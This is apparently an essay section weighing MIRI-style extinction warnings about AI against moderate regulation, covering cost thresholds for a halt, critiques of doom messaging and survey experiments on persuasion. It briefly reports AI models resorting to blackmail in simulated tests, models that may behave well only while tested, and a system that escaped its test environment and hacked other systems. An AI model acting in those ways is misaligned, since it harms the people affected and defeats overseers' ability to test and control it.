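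The threshold for a halt also depends on what else governments could do. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent and favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, meaning many measures that each help a little. Suppose those measures together cost $3 trillion and removed 30 per cent of the risk. A halt that removed 50 per cent would then cost an extra $297 trillion to remove another 20 points, which is justified only if *p* is at least about 50 per cent. On these numbers, MacAskill would be right to oppose a halt and MIRI would be right to support one.

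People disagree about *r* as much as they do about *p*. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a tentative estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the chance of an AI takeover falls from about 45 per cent under a plan with little political will behind it to about 7 per cent under one with a lot. That is an 84 per cent cut, though he has since estimated a smaller one. If a halt cut the risk by as much, the threshold in the table would fall from 20 to about 12 per cent.

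Licensing can be worth its cost even when disaster is nearly certain. At a *p* of 95 per cent, the licensing rule in the table would prevent an expected $28.5 trillion of losses for $30 billion. MIRI sees little value in such rules because it thinks they remove almost none of the risk. If licensing removed only one part in 100,000 of the risk, it would not be worth its cost even if disaster were certain. Moderates therefore have reason to argue with MIRI about what licensing would achieve, as well as about the odds of extinction.

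According to the review in The Argument, Yudkowsky's answer to those who want to learn more first is that people ground a plane if it has a 50-50 chance of crashing, and run the tests afterwards. This reasoning is sound for a plane because grounding one costs little. A halt to AI development would cost far more, though a 50-50 chance of disaster would still exceed the 20 per cent in the table.

Giving a number has its own drawbacks. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocks AI researchers for trading extinction percentages like students talking late at night in a dormitory. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork. The threshold helps here because a legislator doesn't need to know *p*, only to decide whether it could plausibly be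 above 0.1 per cent.

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to one hostile review, defends the book's title on different grounds. It reads Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90 per cent sure of it. People often make flat assertions without claiming to be infallible. But a legislator who has to weigh a rule against its drawbacks still needs a rough idea of how likely the disaster is. MIRI could honestly give her one by stating its own view and adding that she should support licensing even if she thinks MIRI is a hundred times too worried.

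### Fatalism

MacAskill also worries that people will decide that humanity is doomed, that a ban lasting decades will never happen, and that working on the risk is therefore pointless. He thinks gloomy messages about climate change already have this effect, but he adds that the worry does not excuse misleading anyone about one's views.

Defenders usually reply that the claim is conditional, but listeners can miss the "if" in the title. The chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who praised Yudkowsky and Soares for bringing AI safety into the mainstream, wrote that they were wrong about doom being "inevitable". He may have meant inevitable if anyone builds superintelligence, but he did not say so. MIRI has also encouraged the gloomier reading in the past. Kraus begins his review with a post from April Fools' Day 2022 in which Yudkowsky announced, supposedly as a joke, that MIRI's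 new strategy was "death with dignity".

Even someone who understands the "if" in "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" can despair, because she may think, as MacAskill's imagined listener does, that somebody is bound to build it. The reviewer in The Argument, who shares much of MIRI's alarm, is not optimistic that the world will give up the promised wealth without proof that superintelligence is possible, close and uncontrollable. To answer this fatalism, MIRI has to persuade people that a halt could happen, and the word "if" does not do that.

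A hedged warning, such as one that gives a 20 per cent chance of extinction, may also leave people feeling that they can do nothing about it. Psychologists have studied whether frightening messages lead people to act or to give up, and much of that research concerns efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work and that one can help bring it about.

### Sales pitches, moats and races

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and posted that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent. Some commentators treated the warnings as promotion. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when AI insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work is maximally important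 and demands unprecedented investment. He says this "extinction fantasy" distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Serazio makes a similar case in Fortune's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball adds that the industry's boosters and doomers resemble each other, since both proclaim how powerful the technology is.

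A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, then accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Critics of the industry make a similar charge. Bode writes in *Selling You The End Of The World* that executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the executives get to write.

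Machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those that release their models openly. Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, quoted in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, thinks doomers may help the big firms by accident, because heavy regulation based on fear could produce rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

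Tan's version doesn't depend on anyone lying, so proving that MIRI is sincere doesn't refute it. But it is a stronger argument against licensing than against a halt. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that governments should license companies to train AI models, Emad Mostaque, who then ran a smaller rival, called licences "a kinda moat", according to The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all*. A licence can keep competitors out, whereas an international halt would stop OpenAI too. The risk is that MIRI's alarm creates public demand for regulation, which large companies then turn into rules that suit them.

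There are good answers to the claim that companies invented the warnings. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, and that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the public-relations theory is "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products (openparliament.ca). Big Technology argues that warnings that lead politicians to propose pauses, just as the companies prepare to sell shares to the public, would be a massive failure as marketing, though they can help the careers of the people who give them.

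Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the charge of fear-mongering in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the book's website. They say they told Altman and Elon Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also note that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but left it out when he listed possible concerns for Congress in 2023. A company trying to scare lawmakers with extinction would hardly have done that. As they say, whether executives profit from talking about a danger has no bearing on whether it exists.

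The charge can do damage even if it is false. Talking Points Memo described critics of AI, mostly left-leaning, who reflexively dismissed Coxon's warning as an attempt to scare people. Many of these critics would presumably support strict rules for AI companies, so campaigners lose natural allies. Still, Coxon and Hubinger gave hedged warnings, and both had worked for AI companies. Some campaigners think the public is suspicious because it hears about extinction mainly from executives who never ask anyone to stop them. If so, an outsider who says "everyone dies, so ban it" should sound less like a salesman than an executive who says "it might be dangerous, so license us".

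The charge that extinction warnings feed an AI race has more historical support. In the comments on his blog post, Aaronson wrote that Yudkowsky alerted people such as Musk and Google's founders to the idea that human-level AI might come soon, which played a direct role in the founding of DeepMind and then OpenAI. He called this "one of the greatest ironies of our lifetimes". Musk and the others seem to have accepted that AI would be powerful but rejected the advice not to build it.

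A government could do the same. A leader who hears of a 10 per cent chance of disaster also hears of a 90 per cent chance of the greatest prize in history, and she may not want a rival to win it. If she believes that superintelligence will kill everyone no matter who builds it, she has no prize to race for. So a warning stated with certainty may do less harm here than a hedged one, provided that she believes it. But if she takes in only that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, MIRI will have repeated the mistake that Aaronson describes.

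### Counter-mobilisation

Drastic demands may also prompt opponents to organise. A company that has never thought about AI policy may hire lobbyists once it hears that campaigners want to ban its main product, long before the campaigners have enough supporters to win anything.

This is the reverse of the bargaining argument, and the same invented numbers illustrate it. Licensing costs a company 5, a halt would cost it 100, and campaigners have raised the chance of a halt from 1 to 8 per cent. If the company does nothing, it expects to lose 8. If it accepts licensing and the chance of a halt falls back to 1 per cent, it expects to lose 5 + 1 = 6. But if spending 3 on lobbying would block licensing and also bring the chance of a halt back to 1 per cent, it would expect to lose only 3 + 1 = 4, so it should fight. It settles with the moderates only if lobbying costs more than licensing. Lobbying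 is likely to be cheapest early on, when few voters care about the issue.

Leicht's example is the 2025 attempt to stop American states from passing AI laws. Ninety-nine senators voted to strike the proposal, and he credits the result partly to opposition that looked spontaneous and reached them through figures such as Steve Bannon. He argues that if campaigners had visibly organised this opposition, the proposal's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. He instead recommends groups with a narrow focus, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with laws on child sexual abuse material. Soares and Yudkowsky's objection to deepfake laws applies to these laws too.

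Another reply is that opponents attack moderate proposals too. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols and undergo outside audits. It did not ask for a halt, but it still met fierce opposition. Clark did not say in his essay that everyone would die, and he wrote about learning to "tame it and live together", yet Sacks accused his company, Anthropic, of fear-mongering and of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) described the quarrel as being as much about state rules as federal ones. The person who had questioned policymakers about their meetings told tlevin that opponents of regulation have a strong incentive to make almost any rule look extreme. If so, moderates gain less from restraint than they hope, though it is still easier for opponents to quote someone demanding a worldwide ban than to make licensing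 sound frightening.

The table lists observations that would support each argument, and others that would count against it.

| Argument | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Officials who have just heard a demand for a halt rate a moderate group as less credible than similar officials who have not | Their rating of the moderate group stays the same or rises |
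| Burden of proof | People who hear "will kill everyone" support licensing less than people who hear "might", and give doubts about the certainty as their reason | Both groups support licensing equally, or the first group supports it more |
| Fatalism | People who hear the unhedged message believe in the danger more but sign, write or vote less | Belief and action rise together |
| Hype | People who hear the warning become keener to buy or invest in AI, or trust the speaker less because they suspect a sales motive | They suspect executives of a sales motive but not campaigners who want a ban |
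| Regulatory capture | After a wave of alarm, legislators pass rules that large companies helped to write and small ones cannot afford | The rules fall mainly on the largest companies |
| Feeding a race | Governments or investors cite the warnings as a reason to build faster | They cite the warnings as a reason to slow down |
| Counter-mobilisation | Lobbying against licensing rises soon after prominent demands for a halt, and more than it does after mild bills | Lobbying follows the cost of the bills under debate, whatever campaigners say |

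## Experiments on whether extinction warnings change beliefs and support for rules

Researchers have tested some of these predictions by giving people a warning about AI and then asking what they think. Extinction warnings usually make people rate the danger somewhat higher, and they do not seem to make people care less about the harms AI already causes. Their effect on support for regulation is less clear, because few researchers have asked about it. The main gap is that these experiments provide almost no evidence on whether saying AI "will" cause extinction has a different effect from saying it "might".

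### Belief in the danger

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes one of the earlier tests, from 2023, in which Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants answered questions, read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction, and then answered the same questions again. The material included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning and a 500-word explainer from Vox. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. When asked to list events that could end humanity, about 40 per cent of participants ranked AI higher the second time or added it to the list. This share ranged from 26 to 64 per cent, depending on what they had read or watched.

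Georgiadis had no comparison group. Her participants gave a number, watched an alarming video and then gave the number again, so they could have guessed what she hoped to see. A group that watched an unrelated video would have shown how much of the rise came from such guessing. She also did not check how long the effect lasted.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran a much stronger test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024 they carried out three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, all about AI as a catastrophic risk, all about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about AI's benefits,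 while a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

People who saw the catastrophic headlines rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe than the control group did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or roughly 7 and 6 per cent of the scale's range. The effect is modest, but it came from only five headlines. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They thought the two would matter about equally if they happened.

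### Concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test Richard Seymour's claim in Jacobin that the "extinction fantasy" distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. If he is right, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than people who have read nothing.

The table gives the effect of the catastrophic headlines compared with no headlines. The figure in brackets is the adjusted p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

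| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| How likely present harms are (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| How much present harms would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

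Only the last row gives the distraction theory any support. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. The correction for multiple tests matters here because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If all of them had been false, about three or four would still have passed an uncorrected test by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45).

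This is good evidence that extinction headlines do not make individuals stop caring about present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Governments could still be distracted, because a legislature has limited hearing time and money, while a participant filling in rating scales can worry about everything at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

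The danger that worries people most may not be the best one for campaigners to choose, because people may worry about a problem and do nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) therefore compared AI themes in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* by how well they mobilise the public.

### A longer read

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages to read, rather than five headlines that take about a minute. They mainly tested whether it matters if a writer says that an AI model "thinks" or describes it as a tool. They gave 718 Americans neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, edited to contain more or less of this human-like language, and found that the wording made little or no difference to people's opinions.

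To test whether a single reading session could change anyone's mind, the researchers gave another 97 people a packet they called "Doomsday." It contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulated tests. None of the participants had a background in computer science, and the researchers excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong.

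On a five-point scale, the Doomsday readers' average view of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, where lower means more negative. Their confidence that testing can make AI safe fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, but the four groups that read neutral articles can serve as a rough control. Both averages rose slightly in all four, by between 0.05 and 0.27 points. Compared with the neutral articles, the Doomsday packet lowered each average by about half a point. That is a large change for one sitting, though the participants were paid to read carefully.

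The packet's effect on fear of losing control of AI is less clear. Agreement with statements about losing control fell by 0.14 points among the Doomsday readers, but the statements were more extreme the second time. Before reading, people said whether they agreed that humans might rely too much on AI, and afterwards whether they agreed that humans might be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell more among people who had read the neutral articles, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points, so the packet may have kept concern higher than it would otherwise have been. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, and they treat the result as inconclusive.

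The drop in confidence about testing could matter for moderates who want compulsory audits. A voter who learns that AI models may behave well only during tests could reasonably doubt the value of testing. She might then want stricter rules or a halt, or decide that regulation is useless. The researchers did not ask about policy, so nobody knows which reaction is most common.

### An evening at Harvard

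Only one of these tests was built around MIRI's own message. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

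About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, using the middle of each range.

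The jump in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of the audience did not change their answer. Those who did were mostly people who had heard least about the subject.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
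| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

There is some evidence that the message persuades newcomers, but the evidence that it puts off experts rests on two people, 20 per cent of a group of ten. The ten described themselves as experts, and Kestin and Soares did not check. They suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, but experts may simply have heard the message's arguments before.

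The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Few people who think the idea is ridiculous would attend a talk about it. Half of those who came did not complete both surveys, and they may have been less impressed than those who did.

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who wanted them to, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymous answers reduce this pressure but don't remove it. Soares was also the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. He and Kestin disclose most of these limits, but a sceptic would want someone else to repeat the test, with half of the audience attending a different talk about AI.

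Even so, the result helps show how people take MIRI's claim. After an hour on a book whose title says that everyone dies, the typical listener put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent if nobody intervenes. Such listeners were alarmed but less certain than Soares, and that would be enough for many of the policies he wants. But, like the people who endorsed the book, they had heard the reasons behind its title.

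### Support for rules and for a pause

The most direct evidence on what people want governments to do comes from Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read nothing, and each of the others read a different article she had written about AI risk. All three articles explained that future AI systems might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused them or because people lost control of them. One article covered only the dangers, one was more hopeful and described promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

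The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. Of those who read it, 9 per cent gave existential risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 per cent of those who read nothing. The article's readers were also a third as likely to choose the lowest rating. But they found it less credible than the other articles, which limited its effect.

Roniger then asked two policy questions. One was whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support for this. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so she did not show that hope works better than fear. Her analysis suggests that the hopeful article did well because readers found it more credible and became more confident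 that regulation would work, a form of efficacy. People who felt more afraid were also more likely to support the agency.

The other question was about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was highest among people who read the frightening article. People who felt more fear tended to support a pause more, and those who felt more hope tended to support it less.

If these results are right, moderates and MIRI may need different messages. People who want a licensing agency should explain how it would work and why it would help, while those who want to stop AI development may lose support by sounding too hopeful about making AI safe. But a six-month pause is a much smaller request than an international halt with no end date, and people who support the pause may reject the halt.

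The explanation also has problems. Roniger randomly assigned the articles, but she could not randomly assign fear or the belief that regulation would work. Existing trust in government agencies might have led some people to find the hopeful article credible, think regulation effective and support the new agency. A reader of her published summary also pointed out that there was only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the articles may have caused the results. Roniger says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks people to interpret her findings with caution.

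Her results slightly ease the worry that such warnings make people fatalistic. People who had read the frightening article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months. The effect was small, and people often don't do what they tell a survey they will, but if the article had left readers feeling helpless, one would expect them to be less likely to say this than the control group.

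Other evidence on policy is thinner. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 research note, reports an experiment within a nationally representative American survey. People who read about AI as a source of social progress were more supportive of AI than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The comparison does not show whether the negative text reduced support or the positive one increased it, and calling AI a Pandora's box is a weaker warning than saying it could cause extinction.

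*Effective AI Outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 80 per cent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation, but this is weak evidence because they were judging their own change of mind. Georgiadis's evidence on policy is also weak. She found wide support for government regulation among people whose awareness of the risk had risen, but this does not show that the awareness caused the support.

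*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which reports a later survey, concludes that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction is still unlikely. But it also finds that people who know about the risk often support drastic measures such as a compulsory pause, as do some people who had not heard of it. If this is right, campaigners may be able to win support for a pause from people they have never persuaded about superintelligence.

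### The missing test of certainty

None of these researchers varied how certain the warning sounded while keeping the predicted disaster the same. Hoes and Gilardi changed the subject of the headlines. Roniger changed the emotional tone, and all three of her articles presented catastrophe as a possibility. Despite its name, the Doomsday packet is also mostly hedged, with one extract describing AI that "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The Harvard participants all heard the same talk. No published experiment is known to isolate the effect of certainty, although campaign groups may have run one privately.

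This leaves the dispute between MIRI and its critics about wording largely untested. Roniger's frightening article made people more worried but was also less credible. "Everyone will die" might increase both effects, and nobody knows which would be larger, so evidence that a hedged warning raises concern doesn't show that an unhedged one would raise it more. Hou and colleagues found that changing an article's wording did not matter much when the substance stayed the same, but replacing "might" with "will" changes the substance.

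Hou and colleagues' method would suit the missing experiment well. Researchers could edit one article into four versions, each saying that superintelligence either might or will kill everyone, and calling for either licensing or a halt. A fifth group would read an unrelated article. All participants would then say whether they support licensing and a halt, and how much they trust the writer and a separate organisation that only wants audits. Including both demands would show whether readers are reacting to the certainty or to the halt.

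The experiment would need many participants, since the difference between two warnings is probably smaller than the difference between a warning and nothing. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size *δ* at the usual threshold, the number of people who need to read each wording is roughly

*n* = 15.7 × *σ*² / *δ*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Suppose that *σ* is 1 on a five-point scale, and that switching from "might" to "will" has half the effect that Hoes and Gilardi found for catastrophic headlines in their first experiment, or 0.14 points. Each wording then needs about 800 readers. If the effect is only a quarter as large, each needs about 3,200. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for one experiment, so the smaller version is well within reach, and the larger one would cost little compared with a film for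 cinemas.

The researchers should also show half of the participants a reply from a sceptic. The burden-of-proof objection concerns people who have heard the claim attacked, so the experiment can't test it without showing some participants such an attack.

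## Tests of which AI warnings make people act

Experiments such as Hoes and Gilardi's measure people's beliefs about AI, which lead to action only some of the time. Politicians pay more attention to action. A person can believe that AI might kill everyone, say so to a pollster and never mention it to her representative.

Before a worried person acts, she has to see AI as a political problem, know what to ask for, think that asking might work and find the time. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a survey in which 57 per cent of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. But in focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

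Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, says polls show majorities in favour of stronger regulation, and even of pauses in risky research, while few people join campaigns or put pressure on politicians. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek grants, calls this the "mobilization gap". Low salience is part of the reason. In a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. That may already be out of date in the United States. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) says AI rose in salience there more than any other issue in 2025, but gives no figures.

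### Choosing the best and worst message

Trippenbach and Scala work for Seismic, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Their two co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four want governments to reduce the risk of catastrophe but think campaigners should start with harms that people already recognise. They present their message test as support for that view.

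An online survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 compared 18 messages written for the study, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Each person saw each message about three times on average (15 × 4 / 18 = 3.3). This method makes people choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly.

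The table shows a simple version with invented numbers, in which 100 people each see the same four messages once. A message's score is the number of people who chose it as most compelling minus the number who chose it as least compelling.

| Theme | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 5 | +40 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| Privacy | 0 | 25 | −25 |
| Extinction | 20 | 60 | −40 |

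The extinction message scores lowest, but 20 people found it the most compelling of the four, and nobody said that about privacy. A campaign looking for a few committed volunteers would do better with extinction than with privacy. The scores add up to zero because each person picks one most compelling and one least compelling message, so some messages must score below zero even if all four would persuade people to act.

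In the real test, messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and the three on that theme performed the most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest people. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. A message's theme mattered more than its tactic, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story.

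Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could noticeably lower its average. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did very badly. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero, because people picked the other two messages as best and worst almost equally often. Different wording might have helped existential risk too, but that theme did poorly in nearly every group, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole result.

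Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" makes people defend themselves against thoughts of death, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Like the earlier experiments, their test did not isolate the effect of certainty.

The test also relied on people to predict what would move them, and they can be wrong. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial with more than 350,000 British Facebook users. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, Shreedhar says that people had asked for gentle, polite messages, but urgent messages telling them what to do worked better. The result weakens any ranking based on what people say would motivate them. It doesn't support extinction warnings, however, because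 the pictures that worked showed floods close to home.

Trippenbach and colleagues looked at what people searched for on Google. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning in May 2023, but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and his family's lawsuit over his use of a chatbot. This supports the researchers' case for emphasizing concrete harms, but it compares responses to a statement with responses to a death. A disaster in which an AI system escaped human control might also lead people to search for regulation. The researchers call their search data illustrative but limited.

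### The British trial

Social Change Lab's trial of March 2026 was larger. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder new to AI safety, the lab had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then measured how willing they were to act. The trial was randomised and preregistered. On the lab's index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

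An index that sets the top theme to 100 shows how the themes compare, but not how large any theme's effect was. Each row of this table of invented numbers would give extinction a score of 14.

| What the index might measure | Willing to act after reading nothing | After reading about the environment | After reading about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over reading nothing, small effects | 30% | 35% | 30.7% |
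| Gain over reading nothing, large effects | 30% | 80% | 37% |
| Share willing to act, with no comparison group | Not measured | 50% | 7% |

In the first row, the extinction warning has almost no effect, and the environmental warning has little effect either. In the second, the extinction warning persuades seven more people in every hundred, which would be a useful gain for a campaign. In the third, it is unclear whether the extinction article encouraged people to act or discouraged them.

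The lab planned eight groups in its funding proposal. If the trial kept that design, each group had about 430 people. With groups of that size, chance could explain the 4.3-point gap between the two themes in the first row, but not a gap of 43 points, as in the second or third row.

The signatures are stronger evidence than stated intentions, but the "more than a quarter" figure combines all participants. It does not show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others, which campaigners would need to know to choose a theme.

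According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. As with fear in Roniger's experiment, the lab could not randomly assign anger, so this does not show that anger caused people to act. Timing may also have affected the ranking, because anger about child safety surged in the written answers during the week when the scandal over sexualised images of people made by xAI's chatbot, Grok, was at its height.

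Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but well behind the environment in the British one. Extinction came last in both, a result made somewhat more credible by the researchers' use of different methods in different countries. Neither research group was hostile to AI safety, though both favoured a broad public movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Social Change Lab had already concluded that most advocacy was "disconnected from broader public energy".

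The LessWrong post is a second-hand account, and one of its other figures is doubtful. It says Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite the foundation's survey as evidence that concern was holding steady at around 60 per cent. The figures may come from different questions, but they can't both describe the same trend.

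The post also argues that real campaigns match the trial's results. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less time than marching, and the town's residents were fighting a single local decision that they could win.

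The march also tested more than the extinction message. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, and the marchers' concerns included labour, art and democracy. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people. The growth could mean that a wider set of complaints brings out more people, which would support the post's advice better than the post's own comparison does.

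### Leading up to extinction

Campaigners can talk about both jobs and extinction in the same speech. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, tested that approach. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July 2026 and again in August. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of the message.

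The script began with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then moved to future catastrophes, including people using AI to cause mass harm and AI threatening humans, before asking for specific rules. In July, the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

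Between the two rounds, the full extent of the breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, became public. OpenAI's system had escaped its closed test environment and hacked other systems. Engagious then replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the breach, placed between the present and future problems. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

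Soares recommends citing authorities to people who dismiss the danger. The July result counts against citing company heads, at least to conservatives, but Engagious did not test independent scientists, who have less to gain from making AI sound powerful. The August result suggests that describing an event people can picture works better than citing a famous name.

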